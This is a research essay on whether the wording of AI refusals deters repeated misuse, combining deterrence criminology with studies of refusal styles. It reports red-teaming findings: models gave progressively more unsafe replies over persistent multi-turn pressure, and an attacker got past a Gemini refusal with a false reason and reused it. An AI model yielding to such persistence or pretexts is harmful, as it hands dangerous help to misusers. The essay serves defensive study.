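# Can the wording of AI refusals deter repeated misuse attempts?

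## How deterrence works and where a refusal fits in

A refusal is an AI chatbot's reply that declines all or part of a request. A misuse attempt is a request that the provider's rules forbid because it could cause harm. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to read his former partner's messages without her noticing, and the chatbot replies that it cannot help with getting into someone else's phone. He can drop the idea, or he can rephrase the request, perhaps by claiming that the phone is his own. He can also open a new account and ask again with a clean record, or try another tool, such as a rival chatbot or a model that runs on his own computer.

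Deterrence means discouraging an act through the prospect of a bad consequence. Most of what researchers know about it comes from the study of crime, whose terms also apply to AI misuse with small changes. Persistence means further misuse attempts by the same person after a refusal or a warning, for example by rephrasing the request or opening a new account. Displacement occurs when someone prevented from committing an offence commits it elsewhere, at another time, by another method or with another tool, as when a user who has been refused turns to a different AI tool.

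### Certainty, severity and speed

In 1764 the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued that a mild punishment deters better than a harsh one if the mild one is certain. In *Deterrence*, a review of the modern evidence, Nagin defines the three quantities that theorists have used since Beccaria. Certainty is the probability that a crime leads to a sanction. Severity is how onerous the sanction is. Speed, which criminologists also call celerity, is how soon the sanction follows the crime.

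Chatbot users face two kinds of certainty. Certainty of refusal is the chance that the system declines a given attempt, and certainty of sanction is the chance that the provider detects the attempt and punishes it, with anything from a warning to an account ban to a police referral. These chances can differ widely. For example, a system might refuse nine attempts in ten while its provider punishes one in a hundred. A user who is refused but not punished loses little more than the time spent typing the request.

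Reviewers of crime research mostly agree that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity does. Nagin narrows this to the certainty of being caught, because almost all the evidence is about that and very little is about what courts do afterwards. He puts most trust in evidence from sudden changes in policing that were not a response to the crime rate. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which is less affected by visible patrols, changed less. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, police roughly doubled patrols at some crime hot spots, and total crime calls fell by 6% to 13%.

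Harsher sentences have achieved much less. A programme in Richmond, Virginia, threatened felons who used guns with far longer federal prison terms, and it had no apparent deterrent effect. When young American men came under the adult courts, they raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but the offending they reported showed no convincing change. California's "three strikes" law had more effect. People one conviction away from 25 years or more in prison had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group, though the law's cost was probably well above its benefit. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed the economics literature and also found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less that it responds to harsher sentences.

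The popular version of the finding is bolder. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US National Institute of Justice (NIJ) summary of a 2013 essay by Nagin, calls the certainty of getting caught a "vastly more powerful" deterrent than the punishment. That claim needs several qualifications before anyone applies it to chatbots.

Even a comparatively powerful deterrent may have little effect. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, concludes that deterrence often works but that its effects are usually weak. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. Certainty also deters people only if the consequence is unpleasant. Nagin describes an experiment in which the near-certain prospect of a short but unpleasant jail term made people pay overdue court fines.

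Some of the older evidence is also poor. Mungan and Klick (2016), in *Identifying Criminals' Risk Preferences*, criticize a much-cited 1991 study of Californian arrest records. The study's conclusion that certainty mattered more than severity was based largely on the fact that only its estimate for certainty was statistically significant. They find a 1995 laboratory experiment more convincing, in which students and prison inmates could rig bids for money at the risk of a penalty. The inmates responded more to the certainty of the penalty, and the students more to its severity. Most people who use a chatbot presumably resemble the students, so the rule that certainty deters more than severity may fit them less well than it fits the offenders who supplied most of the data.

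The reviewers differ on how much speed matters. Tyler ranks it second, ahead of severity. Nagin notes that researchers have seldom measured it and that its effect is unclear even in theory, since some people would rather get a punishment over with. Refusals arrive within seconds, while bans and referrals may take much longer.

Deterrence depends on what people believe about punishment. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022) found that people's rankings of punishments by certainty, severity and speed did not match the actual rankings. Apel gives a more optimistic account in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, in which people know the legal penalties imperfectly but do notice changes in enforcement, especially for behaviour that concerns them personally. Because beliefs can differ from the facts, wording has some room to influence them. Stated monitoring, which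 means telling users that the provider records or reviews their activity or may report it, is an attempt to do this.

### Offenders who adapt

Deterrence can reduce or change offending without stopping it, an effect called restrictive deterrence. *Advancing restrictive deterrence* (Moeller, Copes and Hochstetler, 2016) describes offenders who keep offending but do it less often, less seriously or for a shorter time, or who shift to other times, places and tactics. *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses* (Guan and Lo, 2021) cites the criminologist Bruce Jacobs's distinction between probabilistic restrictive deterrence, in which offenders commit fewer offences, and particularistic restrictive deterrence, in which they learn skills for evading detection.

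The division matters to an AI provider, as the man with the phone question shows. If a monitoring notice leads him to ask once a month instead of daily, the provider has gained something. But he might instead respond by splitting his request into five innocent-looking pieces, in which case the provider may have gained nothing. Its logs will show the same fall in openly forbidden requests either way, so it cannot tell the two outcomes apart by counting flagged messages.

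### Changing the setting

Situational crime prevention changes the immediate setting of an offence rather than the offender's character, so that offending takes more effort, carries more risk, brings less reward or is harder to excuse. Ronald Clarke, the British criminologist behind the approach, had to answer from the start the objection that it only displaces crime. In *Situational crime prevention*, Clarke (1980) reports the conventional view of the time that such measures merely suppress an impulse, which then comes out on another occasion, perhaps in a more harmful form. Studies of hot-spot policing have mostly found that crime did not move to nearby streets, and some found that it also fell beyond the targeted area, an effect called diffusion of benefits. These findings may not carry over to AI refusals, because switching to another chatbot takes less effort than moving to another neighbourhood.

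In 2003, Derek Cornish and Clarke published a grid of 25 techniques, which Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher* reprints. The grid has five columns: increase the effort, increase the risks, reduce the rewards, reduce provocations and remove excuses. Several techniques need only words, so a refusal message can use them. In the table below, the everyday examples come from *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, and the right-hand column applies the techniques to the man's request.

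| Technique | Everyday example | Possible content of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Set rules | Harassment codes | The rule against entering other people's devices |
| Post instructions | "Private Property" | "I don't help with reading someone else's messages" |
| Alert conscience | "Shoplifting is stealing" | A reminder that this is spying on her |
| Assist compliance | Litter bins | A lawful route, such as asking her for the shared photos |
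| Reduce frustrations | Polite service | A courteous tone with no accusation |
| Reduce anonymity | Taxi driver IDs | A reminder that the request is tied to his account |
| Strengthen formal surveillance | Red light cameras | A statement that staff review flagged chats |

Rules, instructions and appeals to conscience remove excuses. Someone who has read them can no longer tell himself that he did not know the rules or that misuse harms nobody. The techniques in the last two rows raise the perceived risk. Another entry in the grid, "censor details of modus operandi", resembles partial compliance, in which the reply gives general, safe information and leaves out the harmful details. The first technique in the grid, target hardening (steering locks, for example), corresponds to how reliably the system refuses, not to how it words the refusal.

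Few rigorous studies have tested these ideas online. *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), a factsheet from the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, found that only one technique, the warning banner, had evidence that met its standard, and the results were mixed. Older knowledge about warnings in general can also help. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, in *Online messages to reduce users’ engagement with child sexual abuse material*, report that an effective warning attracts attention, is easy to understand and believe, comes from a credible source and tells people explicitly how to avoid the harm. A bare "I can't help with that" is easy to understand but has few of the other qualities.

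### A model of the decision to try again

A small formula makes it easier to see which of these levers does what. The user tries again if

pB − c − qS > 0

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, B the benefit of success, c the effort of one more try, q the chance that the try brings a sanction, and S the severity of that sanction. This model is related to one that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968, in which people offend when the expected benefit outweighs the threat of punishment. If every attempt that gets past the refusal succeeds, the certainty of refusal is 1 − p.

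As an illustration, let B = 10, c = 0.5, S = 20, p = 0.10 and q = 0.01, in arbitrary units of value. Three possible changes compare as follows.

| Change | pB | c | qS | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| Halve p to 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Double q to 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Double S to 40 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 |

At the starting values, the man tries again. Halving the share of attempts that get through would stop him, but doubling either the number of bans or their severity would not. This result depends on sanctions being rare. Halving p lowers his expected gain by pB/2, while doubling q lowers it by qS, so better refusals deter him more than more frequent sanctions whenever pB is more than twice qS. Where providers already punish a large share of attempts, more frequent sanctions can be the stronger deterrent.

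In this model, doubling q, the certainty of sanction, also has the same effect as doubling S, its severity, because only their product matters. The formula therefore does not predict the finding in crime data that certainty deters more than severity. How far that finding applies to chatbots depends on what explains it.

### Why certainty might weigh more

Impatience is one explanation. A longer sentence adds its extra years at the end, and an impatient person gives little weight to years so far away. Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2016), in *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, measured this impatience using a mass pardon that freed more than 20,000 Italian prisoners in 2006. Anyone who reoffended would have the unserved part of the old sentence added to the new one, so two people with the same original sentence faced different penalties for the same future crime, depending only on when they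 had entered prison. Mastrobuoni and Rivers used the fall in reoffending as the penalty grew to estimate an annual discount factor of 0.74, meaning that a punishment a year away counts for 74% of the same punishment today.

With an annual discount factor of 0.74, doubling a sentence of T years multiplies its perceived severity by 1 + 0.74^T. That adds 22% for a five-year sentence and only 5% for a ten-year one. *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia* reports that offending fell only slightly when young people turned 18 and became liable to adult sentences, which also suggests that offenders are extremely impatient, myopic or both. But account bans do not last decades, and at this discount rate a month's delay reduces a ban's perceived severity by only about 2.5%. Impatience of this size therefore explains a good deal about how well prison sentences deter crime, but not much about deterring chatbot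 misuse.

Attitudes to risk are another possible explanation. A 1% chance of losing 40 and a 2% chance of losing 20 have the same expected loss, 0.4, but a cautious person dreads the first more. Doubling the severity of a penalty should therefore deter cautious people more than doubling its certainty. Becker concluded that offenders who respond more to certainty must enjoy risk, but Mungan and Klick show that cautious offenders can also respond more to certainty if they lose the proceeds when caught, or if the law punishes failed attempts. In those cases, better detection reduces the expected benefit of offending as well as raising the expected penalty.

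That account fits chatbots fairly well. When a filter detects a forbidden request, it can both flag the account and block the answer, which raises q and lowers p. Nagin makes a similar distinction for police. Officers act as "apprehension agents" when they arrest people after a crime and as "sentinels" when their presence prevents one, and he attributes most of the deterrent effect of policing to sentinels. A refusal is more like a sentinel, but unlike a patrol car, the user sees it only after making the request.

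Informal consequences probably matter too. People can lose their job or their family's respect after an arrest, whatever the court later decides, so getting caught does much of the harm regardless of the sentence. Chatbot refusals differ because usually nobody else learns about them.

The last explanation concerns how people perceive small chances, and researchers disagree about this. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) relays the argument that people overestimate rare events, so even a small change in a very low perceived risk can have a large effect. Mungan and Klick mention the opposite possibility, that people cannot tell one tiny probability from another and ignore the difference. The best data on serious offenders favour the second view. Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015), in *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, report on 1,354 young offenders interviewed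 over seven years. Below a perceived risk of about 30%, changes in risk made no difference to offending. Between 30% and 90%, offending fell steadily as perceived risk rose, and above 90% it fell faster, as if people treated a high probability as a certainty.

If chatbot users respond like the young offenders, raising the chance of a sanction from 1% to 2% would not deter them unless they believed the chance was many times higher. The chance of a refusal, by contrast, can plausibly exceed 90%. This is an extrapolation, since the offenders were estimating their risk of arrest, and a refusal is much milder than an arrest. The same data also offer some support for vague warnings. For crimes that bring in money, perceived risk near the low end of the scale had a stronger deterrent effect on people who were less sure of their risk.

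### Why consistency matters

A chatbot user who fails can usually try again within a minute, whereas a burglar who fails may get caught. The user therefore cares about the chance of succeeding at least once over many tries. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n for n tries. For ten tries, it is 65% when p = 0.10 and about 10% when p = 0.01. A user with ten minutes to spare will thus probably get what he wants from a system that refuses 90% of forbidden requests.

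Real attempts are not independent. Repeating a prompt is useless if the system always gives the same reply to the same words, while a user who learns from each refusal improves his chances as he goes. The formula also treats p as known, but the user has to estimate it from experience. Suppose he starts out believing that about one try in ten will work, as firmly as if he had already watched ten tries and seen one succeed. After n straight refusals, he estimates his chance at 1/(10 + n). With the other values as before, another try is worth making only while that chance is above 7%, so he gives up after the fifth refusal. If one attempt succeeds and the rest are refused, his estimate after n tries is 2/(10 + n), and he stops after nineteen tries. The provider then faces fourteen more attempts, in addition to any harm from the answer it gave.

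### How an empty threat fades

Beliefs about punishment shift in the same way. Suppose a notice convinces the man that a forbidden request carries a 20% risk of a sanction. A Beta distribution is a standard way to represent such a belief. Beta(2, 8) has an average of 2/10, or 20%, and represents the confidence he would have after seeing two of ten attempts punished. If he then makes ten attempts without a sanction, his belief becomes Beta(2, 18), with an average of 2/20. His perceived risk has halved to 10%, although the notice is still on the screen.

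People do revise their beliefs roughly like this. Matsueda, Kreager and Huizinga followed high-risk young people in Denver and found that perceived risk reflected earlier beliefs plus new experience of crime and arrest. Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders*, estimated that an arrest after one crime raised the perceived chance of getting caught by 6.3%, with experienced offenders reacting less. Miceli, Segerson and Earnhart (2022), in *The Role of Experience in Deterring Crime*, cite a 2007 study by Lance Lochner in which people who avoided arrest lowered their estimates, and people learned mainly from their own record and hardly at all from outside influences. That last result suggests that a notice saying users are monitored, which is an outside influence, may affect a user's beliefs less than ten of their own attempts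 that brought no consequences.

Publicity campaigns have had the same problem. Tyler describes a widely advertised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced the offence only until the public realised that the risk of being caught was still low. Deterrence can fade even when police are actually present. *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots* (2012) revisited an experiment in Philadelphia and found that the deterrent effect decayed during 22-week patrols but not during 12-week ones.

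How fast a threat fades depends on how firmly people believed it. Someone as sure of the 20% as if he had watched a hundred attempts would still put the risk at 18% after ten unpunished tries. If his belief rested on the equivalent of one observation, his estimate would drop below 2%. A vague warning may therefore frighten people more at the start, as the data on young offenders hint, but lose its effect sooner. A single sanction partly restores the threat, raising the man's estimate from 10% to about 14%.

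However, a person who takes the threat seriously makes no attempts, so he learns nothing about the real risk. At S = 20, a believed risk of 10% still leaves the man well below zero. Threats lose their force when people with less to lose test them and tell others what happened. For a user who can replace his account in five minutes, S might be 4. A believed risk of 20% then gives −0.3 and keeps him away, while 10% gives +0.1 and lets him back in. Loughran and colleagues cite a harsher version of this contrast from research on domestic violence in Milwaukee, where arrest deterred men with a job and a marriage but made further violence more likely among men with neither.

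### What wording can change

The wording of a refusal cannot lower p, the chance that the next attempt succeeds, because p depends on the system's training and filters. A stern refusal does not change p if the system then gives a helpful answer to the rephrased question. A refusal that explains too much can even raise p by showing the user which detail to leave out next time.

The wording of a refusal affects the rest. It can make him believe that q is higher or that rephrasing is pointless, and those beliefs last until he tests them. It can make another try feel like more trouble. It can also take away an excuse, which has the same effect as raising c. In the example, a twinge of guilt worth 0.3 would be enough to cancel the gain from trying again. An appeal to conscience doesn't depend on a predicted consequence, so ten tries without one can't disprove it as they could a threat, although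 people may well get used to such appeals.

Tyler would go further and rely less on threats. He argues that people obey mainly when they regard an authority as legitimate, and that legitimacy comes from fair procedure, which includes consistent decisions, reasons and courtesy. The studies he cites concern courts and police, so his argument may not apply to a software company. But he also points to research in which sanctions displaced people's own motives for behaving well. A polite explanation and a threat of a ban may therefore work against each other in the same message.

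Threats also affect people who have done nothing wrong. A support worker at a domestic violence charity might ask how phone spyware works so that she can find it on a client's phone. If B = 2, p = 0.9, c = 0.5 and she sees a 2% chance of a mistaken ban with S = 20, her result is +0.9. A notice that raises that perceived chance to 10% lowers her result to −0.7, and she does not ask. This is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful, legitimate use for fear that someone will watch, misjudge or punish them. The same notice would also deter the man, whose result would be −1.5, for as long as he believed it. A general-purpose chatbot probably has many more users like her than like him.

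## Experiments on how AI systems phrase refusals

Most research on refusal wording examines how a refusal feels to the person who receives it. An early example, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), compared four styles of denial in two studies, one on requests beyond a model's technical abilities and one on requests that its policies ruled out. Participants found brief denials without a reason the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked denials that diverted them to something else.

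### Five ways to answer the same question

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger experiment that also varied the user's motive. They recruited 480 Americans online, who each rated eight chatbot replies, for 3,840 ratings in all. Participants read a neutral question and imagined asking it for a given purpose. One of the 20 questions, similar to the man's request in the earlier example, was how to recover deleted messages from a phone. For that question, the benign purpose was to help a relative recover family messages, and the malicious one was to expose somebody else's private conversations.

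OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the replies in advance, following five strategies. One group of participants saw full answers to benign requests and refusals of malicious ones, while the other group saw the reverse. The table shows invented replies to the phone question and the average change in ratings, on a seven-point scale, compared with a full answer.

| Strategy | Possible reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Frustration |
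|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that." | −3.45 | −2.98 | +2.85 |
| Explanation | "I can't help, because this could expose someone's private messages." | −2.68 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | "I can't go into that, but I can explain how to back up your own phone." | −2.74 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | "It depends on the phone, its backups and how old the messages are." | −1.41 | −1.21 | +1.11 |

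A full answer scored about 5.5 for satisfaction, and a direct refusal lowered the average to about 2. Across all seven ratings of this kind, the drop from partial compliance was 59% to 84% smaller than the drop from a direct refusal. Redirection did no better than explanation, a less favorable result than Wester and colleagues had found for diverting replies.

The partially compliant replies in this experiment gave no sign that anything had been left out, and participants only partly noticed. They rated these replies 1.3 points less compliant than full answers, compared with 4.2 points for direct refusals. Not fully noticing the omission may be why participants liked partial compliance, but it also makes the strategy hard to judge as a deterrent. A user who doesn't realise that information was withheld doesn't learn the rule and has no reason to expect the next attempt to fail. He may ask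 for the missing detail, or he may decide that the chatbot has no more information and give up.

The response strategy explained 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found a reply, compared with 0.04% for the user's motive. Participants preferred full answers even when imagining a malicious purpose.

Zheng and colleagues' own coefficients contradict their qualification that people with a malicious purpose reacted worse to refusals than people with a benign one. Their regression includes a separate penalty of 0.80 points of satisfaction for replies that do not suit the purpose, which in this design applied to every refused benign request and to no refused malicious one. For a direct refusal, the terms that involve motive add up to 0.47 − 0.61 + 0.80 = 0.66, so people with a malicious purpose were about 0.7 points more satisfied. After partial compliance, the two groups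 were equally satisfied. People who imagine a bad purpose presumably expect a refusal, but people who really have one may not feel the same, and Zheng and colleagues could not check how seriously participants took their roles.

### When refusals become frequent

In that experiment, each participant saw each kind of refusal once, and an explanation made refusals somewhat more bearable. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether this benefit survives repetition, though their refusals concerned missing knowledge, not misuse. Each of the 599 participants went through 18 harmless questions on subjects such as health, law and geography. Depending on the participant, the system said it was unable to answer zero, two or four of them. About half of the participants who saw refusals were also given a reason, either that the system had found too little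 relevant information or that the information conflicted.

When refusals were rare, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When refusals were frequent, satisfaction went from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Participants who saw four refusals read each of the two reasons twice, so repetition may have weakened their effect.

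If the pattern carries over to misuse, explanations would help people attempting misuse least, because they are refused almost every time, while the support worker who asks about spyware is refused only occasionally. But this is a large extrapolation from one kind of refusal to another. "I found conflicting information" attributes the problem to the system, whereas a refusal on grounds of harm attributes it to the request.

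Participants also preferred invented answers to refusals, even though they rated the invented answers less accurate than true ones. They did not think a system that sometimes refused was more accurate when it did answer. They seem to have taken each refusal to apply to one question, without concluding anything about how cautious the system was in general. A misuser who reads refusals that way would learn that one wording had failed, and might well try another.

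### Satisfaction and persistence

None of these experiments measured whether people keep trying after a refusal. Participants were paid to rate replies that researchers had prepared. They could not rephrase a question or open a new account, and they had nothing to gain from the harmful answer.

Their ratings also don't clearly show what a real misuser would do. A direct refusal lowered willingness to use the chatbot again by three points. In the support worker's case, that is plainly a drawback. But if the man who wants to read his former partner's messages gave a low score, he might have dropped the idea, or he might be about to try a rival chatbot. If he gave a high score after a gentle refusal, he might have accepted the limit without resentment, or he might think he is close to getting the system to comply.

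Research on how people refuse one another gives some reason to measure politeness and deterrence separately. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) cites a study by Johnson and colleagues of refusals between friends. Refusals softened with words such as "may" and "could" came across as polite, but they did not necessarily deter the friend from repeating the request.

### How current models refuse

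The experiments used replies written in specified styles. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, studied how models reply when no style is specified. They gave 16 models the same 200 harmful requests, covering 14 types of harm. A separate model, GPT-5.5, classified the 3,200 replies after the researchers had checked it against 100 replies they had labelled by hand. In 77% of cases, the model sent a message that did not provide what the user had asked for. The researchers first classified these messages by the reason the model gave.

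| Reason given | Possible reply to the man's request | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | "I can't help with that." | 23% |
| Ability | "I have no access to phones." | 1% |
| Policy | "My guidelines don't allow this." | 6% |
| Ethics | "Reading her messages in secret would violate her privacy." | 70% |

The reason given for a refusal matters because citing policy makes the provider responsible for the refusal, while citing ethics makes the user responsible for having asked. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals.

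The taxonomy also records features that can accompany any refusal. Some are forms of moralising, such as calling the request wrong, recommending a better course of action or stating a general principle. Others are apologies, hedges and expressions of sympathy, which people use to repair relationships. Models moralised often but made little use of this second group, and none used hedges. Li, Wang and colleagues tracked two companies' models over time and found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (Zappavigna, 2025) had described chatbot refusals that opened apologetically and then raised the moral stakes, but newer models have largely dropped the apologetic opening.

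In about 55% of refusals, the AI system suggested a different topic or task, and in 39% it provided a safe alternative, such as general information.

Refusals varied with the type of harm. Those about suicide and self-harm expressed the most sympathy and apology and the least condemnation, although about 40% still presented the request as wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues object to this because people in this situation often already feel ashamed. Refusals about sexual and violent crimes were the most explicit and the least likely to offer an alternative. Yet 23% of refusals about sex crimes expressed concern for the user, compared with 8% of those about hate. Some of this concern assumed that the user was ill. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to explain how to paralyse someone with a knife and then recommended a mental health professional. Li, Wang and colleagues consider such sympathy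 close to an accusation and think it could provoke users into contesting the refusal. That seems right for many users, though someone frightened by their own urges might welcome a helpline number.

The shares for moralising are approximate, because a second AI judge agreed only moderately with the first about when a reply was recommending a morally better course. The differences in how often models refused are easier to trust. They are probably also more important, because persistent users benefit from inconsistency. Models refused 95% of requests involving violent crimes but only 47% of those for specialised advice, such as medical or legal questions. Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode complied with 38% of the harmful requests, compared with 8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

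### Does a moralising refusal provoke another try?

Psychological reactance is the urge to resist when something seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. People who are told not to do something may want to do it more, partly to show that the choice is theirs. This suggests that moralising refusals, now the dominant style, may prompt users to try again because the refusals threaten their sense of freedom and trying again restores it.

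The middle step of this argument, that forceful wording produces reactance and so makes people reject advice, has decent support. Cox and colleagues asked 158 people to imagine intending to do something, such as eat a burger and fries, then showed them a chatbot's response. A blunt "You should not" produced more reactance than a polite suggestion and left people less inclined to follow the advice, though the polite version bored them. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) reports an experiment on advice with 955 people, in which the two-step process the theory predicts fitted the data better than the alternatives. PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* describes a meta-analysis that examined the same sequence in health messages, in which forceful language leads to a perceived threat, then reactance, then rejection of the advice.

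The two ends are weaker. People generally believe that what they eat is their own business. Fewer believe they are entitled to read someone else's messages, and it is hard for people to resent losing a freedom they never thought they had. The support worker has every right to ask her question, so a lecture about privacy may provoke her more than it provokes the man. Advice also leaves people free to do as they like, while a refusal withholds the answer however it is worded, so even the kindest refusal poses some threat to their freedom.

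People who feel a refusal has taken away a freedom can try to restore it by asking again, asking a different chatbot, or complaining. Cox and colleagues measured people's stated intentions to follow advice, and did not measure whether they intended to repeat a refused request.

A moral appeal can provoke guilt, which discourages another attempt, as well as reactance, which encourages one. In the model of the decision to try again, the man's expected gain from another attempt was +0.3. Suppose guilt lowers that gain by 0.5, while the pleasure of defying the machine raises it. If that pleasure is worth less than 0.2, he stops. Above 0.2 he tries again, and above 0.5 the appeal backfires, making him keener than he would have been without it. Nobody has measured either quantity for chatbot users. Zheng and colleagues' ratings are mild evidence against the reactance argument, since refusals that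 gave a reason frustrated and disturbed people less than those that gave none, though giving a reason is not the same as moralizing.

### Counting what abusive users did next

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied the wording of refusals to harmful requests and then counted the misuse attempts that followed. Researchers have done something similar with polite suspension warnings on Twitter. The closest chatbot study examined users who abused the bot itself.

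*Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) studied a bot that Stanford had entered in an Amazon competition. People with an Alexa device could chat to it anonymously, and Stanford AI Lab estimates that more than 10% of conversations contained profanity or overtly offensive language. Over three months in 2020, the bot answered offensive remarks in several ways, and the researchers checked whether the user offended again in the same conversation.

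| Reply | Sample wording | Conversations with another offence |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | "I'd rather not talk about that." | 91.8% |
| Asking why | "Why did you say that?" | 95.2% |
| Avoidance, new topic | The same, then "So, who's your favorite musician?" | 46.6% |
| Reproach, new topic | "That is a very suggestive thing to say", then the question | 47.1% |
| Sympathy, new topic | "Sorry to disappoint", then the question | 43.2% |
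| Avoidance, user's name, new topic | "I'd rather not talk about that, Peter", then the question | 40.6% |

Almost all of the improvement came from changing the topic, which halved the share of conversations with another offence. Reproach made no visible difference. The two groups in this comparison had roughly 1,800 conversations each, so the half-point gap between them has a margin of error of about three points either way. A strong backlash against the reproachful reply is therefore unlikely, at least when the reproach is this mild and comes with a new topic. Sympathy did slightly better than plain avoidance, but Li, Soylu and Manning want more data before relying on that result.

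Using the person's name helped only when combined with a new topic. By itself it left the figure at 93.8%, which is some evidence that a small reminder of identity is not enough to restrain people. The reminder was very small, though, because a first name that someone has volunteered does not identify them. Competition rules kept the researchers from testing the more interesting version, in which the bot tells users that their conversations are not anonymous or private.

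The comparison has some problems. Li, Soylu and Manning state that the bot chose at random among the scripts for each strategy, but they do not state how it chose the strategy. The bot could use a person's name only if they had given it, and people who did so may have been friendlier to begin with. The count also ends with the conversation, so it does not include swearing by users who came back the next day.

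The larger difficulty is that abuse and misuse have different aims. Someone who insults a voice assistant is probably after amusement, and a question about musicians offers another kind. Without that question, the bot's reply gave the user nothing else to talk about. The man who wants his former partner's messages will still want them after a chatbot asks about his taste in music. A redirection might work on him if it served part of what he wants, for instance by helping him write to her to ask for their shared photos. The poor result for "Why did you say that?" may apply to misuse more directly, because a chatbot that asks a refused user for his reasons invites him to supply better ones.

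A large AI provider could run the missing experiment fairly easily. If half of refused users normally try again, about 1,600 refused users per version of the message would be enough to detect a fall to 45% by the usual statistical standards. The researchers would also have to link new accounts to old ones and count how many attempts succeed, because some users might respond by disguising their requests. They could not tell from the logs whether someone had given up or switched to a rival's chatbot.

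## What happens when people keep asking after a refusal

Public chat logs are the obvious place to look for what users do after a refusal. Two collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, together hold about 1.5 million real conversations. However, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *JailbreakHunter* that the anonymous public sites where researchers gather such logs typically attract more misuse attempts than commercial chatbots. Researchers have searched the logs for prompts that got past a model's safeguards, but nobody seems to have published the share of refused users who ask again.

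Even a careful count of retries after refusals would mix honest users with misusers. For example, a log might contain a question about phone spyware, a refusal and then a reworded question. The user could be a support worker clarifying what they meant or a man who wants to read his former partner's messages. The count would also miss misusers who came back the next day or from another account.

AI companies can see more, because they can link conversations and accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish reports on malicious users they have caught. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of November 2025 describes a case in which Gemini refused to help a China-linked attacker, who then gave a false reason for asking and got useful information. The attacker apparently learned from this and used the same false reason for other tasks.

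AI companies' misuse reports do not state how many users gave up after a refusal. The companies choose which cases to publish, and someone who stops after one refusal leaves investigators little to find, so the published cases overrepresent people who persisted.

### Long conversations

Researchers can more easily measure whether repeated asking works, because they can do the asking themselves. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a second copy of each model play a user who kept pursuing the same harmful goal. They tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B, all of which anyone can download. Each conversation began with one of two requests, for specialised medical advice or for dangerous information about building weapons. An automated classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or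 unsafe.

In the short version of the experiment, each side wrote two alternative messages at every turn, and the researchers followed all 2,048 resulting paths up to the model's sixth reply. They repeated this ten times. In the long version, they followed 2,500 separate conversations for each model and request, up to the 51st reply. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier judged safe.

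| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

On average, the share of safe replies fell by 47 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, and by only 19 points over the next 45. Most of the decline therefore came in the first six replies, which a person could get through in a few minutes. About half of the sixth replies were unsafe, so at least that share of conversations had produced something unsafe by then, and probably more, because a model can give an unsafe reply and then a safe one.

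In the long conversations, the classifier generally judged more of the simulated users' messages safe as time went on, but fewer of the models' replies, so the users did not get their results by becoming more openly harmful. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make further concessions more likely, although their experiment cannot isolate the cause. If they are right, a user who started a new conversation should face the high refusal rate of the first reply again, and a provider could gain some protection by closing conversations in which someone keeps pursuing a forbidden goal. Salmani and Lewis themselves recommend safeguards that add up the risk across a whole conversation.

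The figures may not carry over to leading chatbots, because the models tested are fairly small and the researchers ran them without the extra filters that a commercial service can add. The study also used only two requests. The classifier may have rated the latest reply more harshly because it followed a long hostile conversation. The simulated user never got bored or worried about a ban, so the study estimates how much persistence achieves but not how many people would persist.

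### The US government's covert tests

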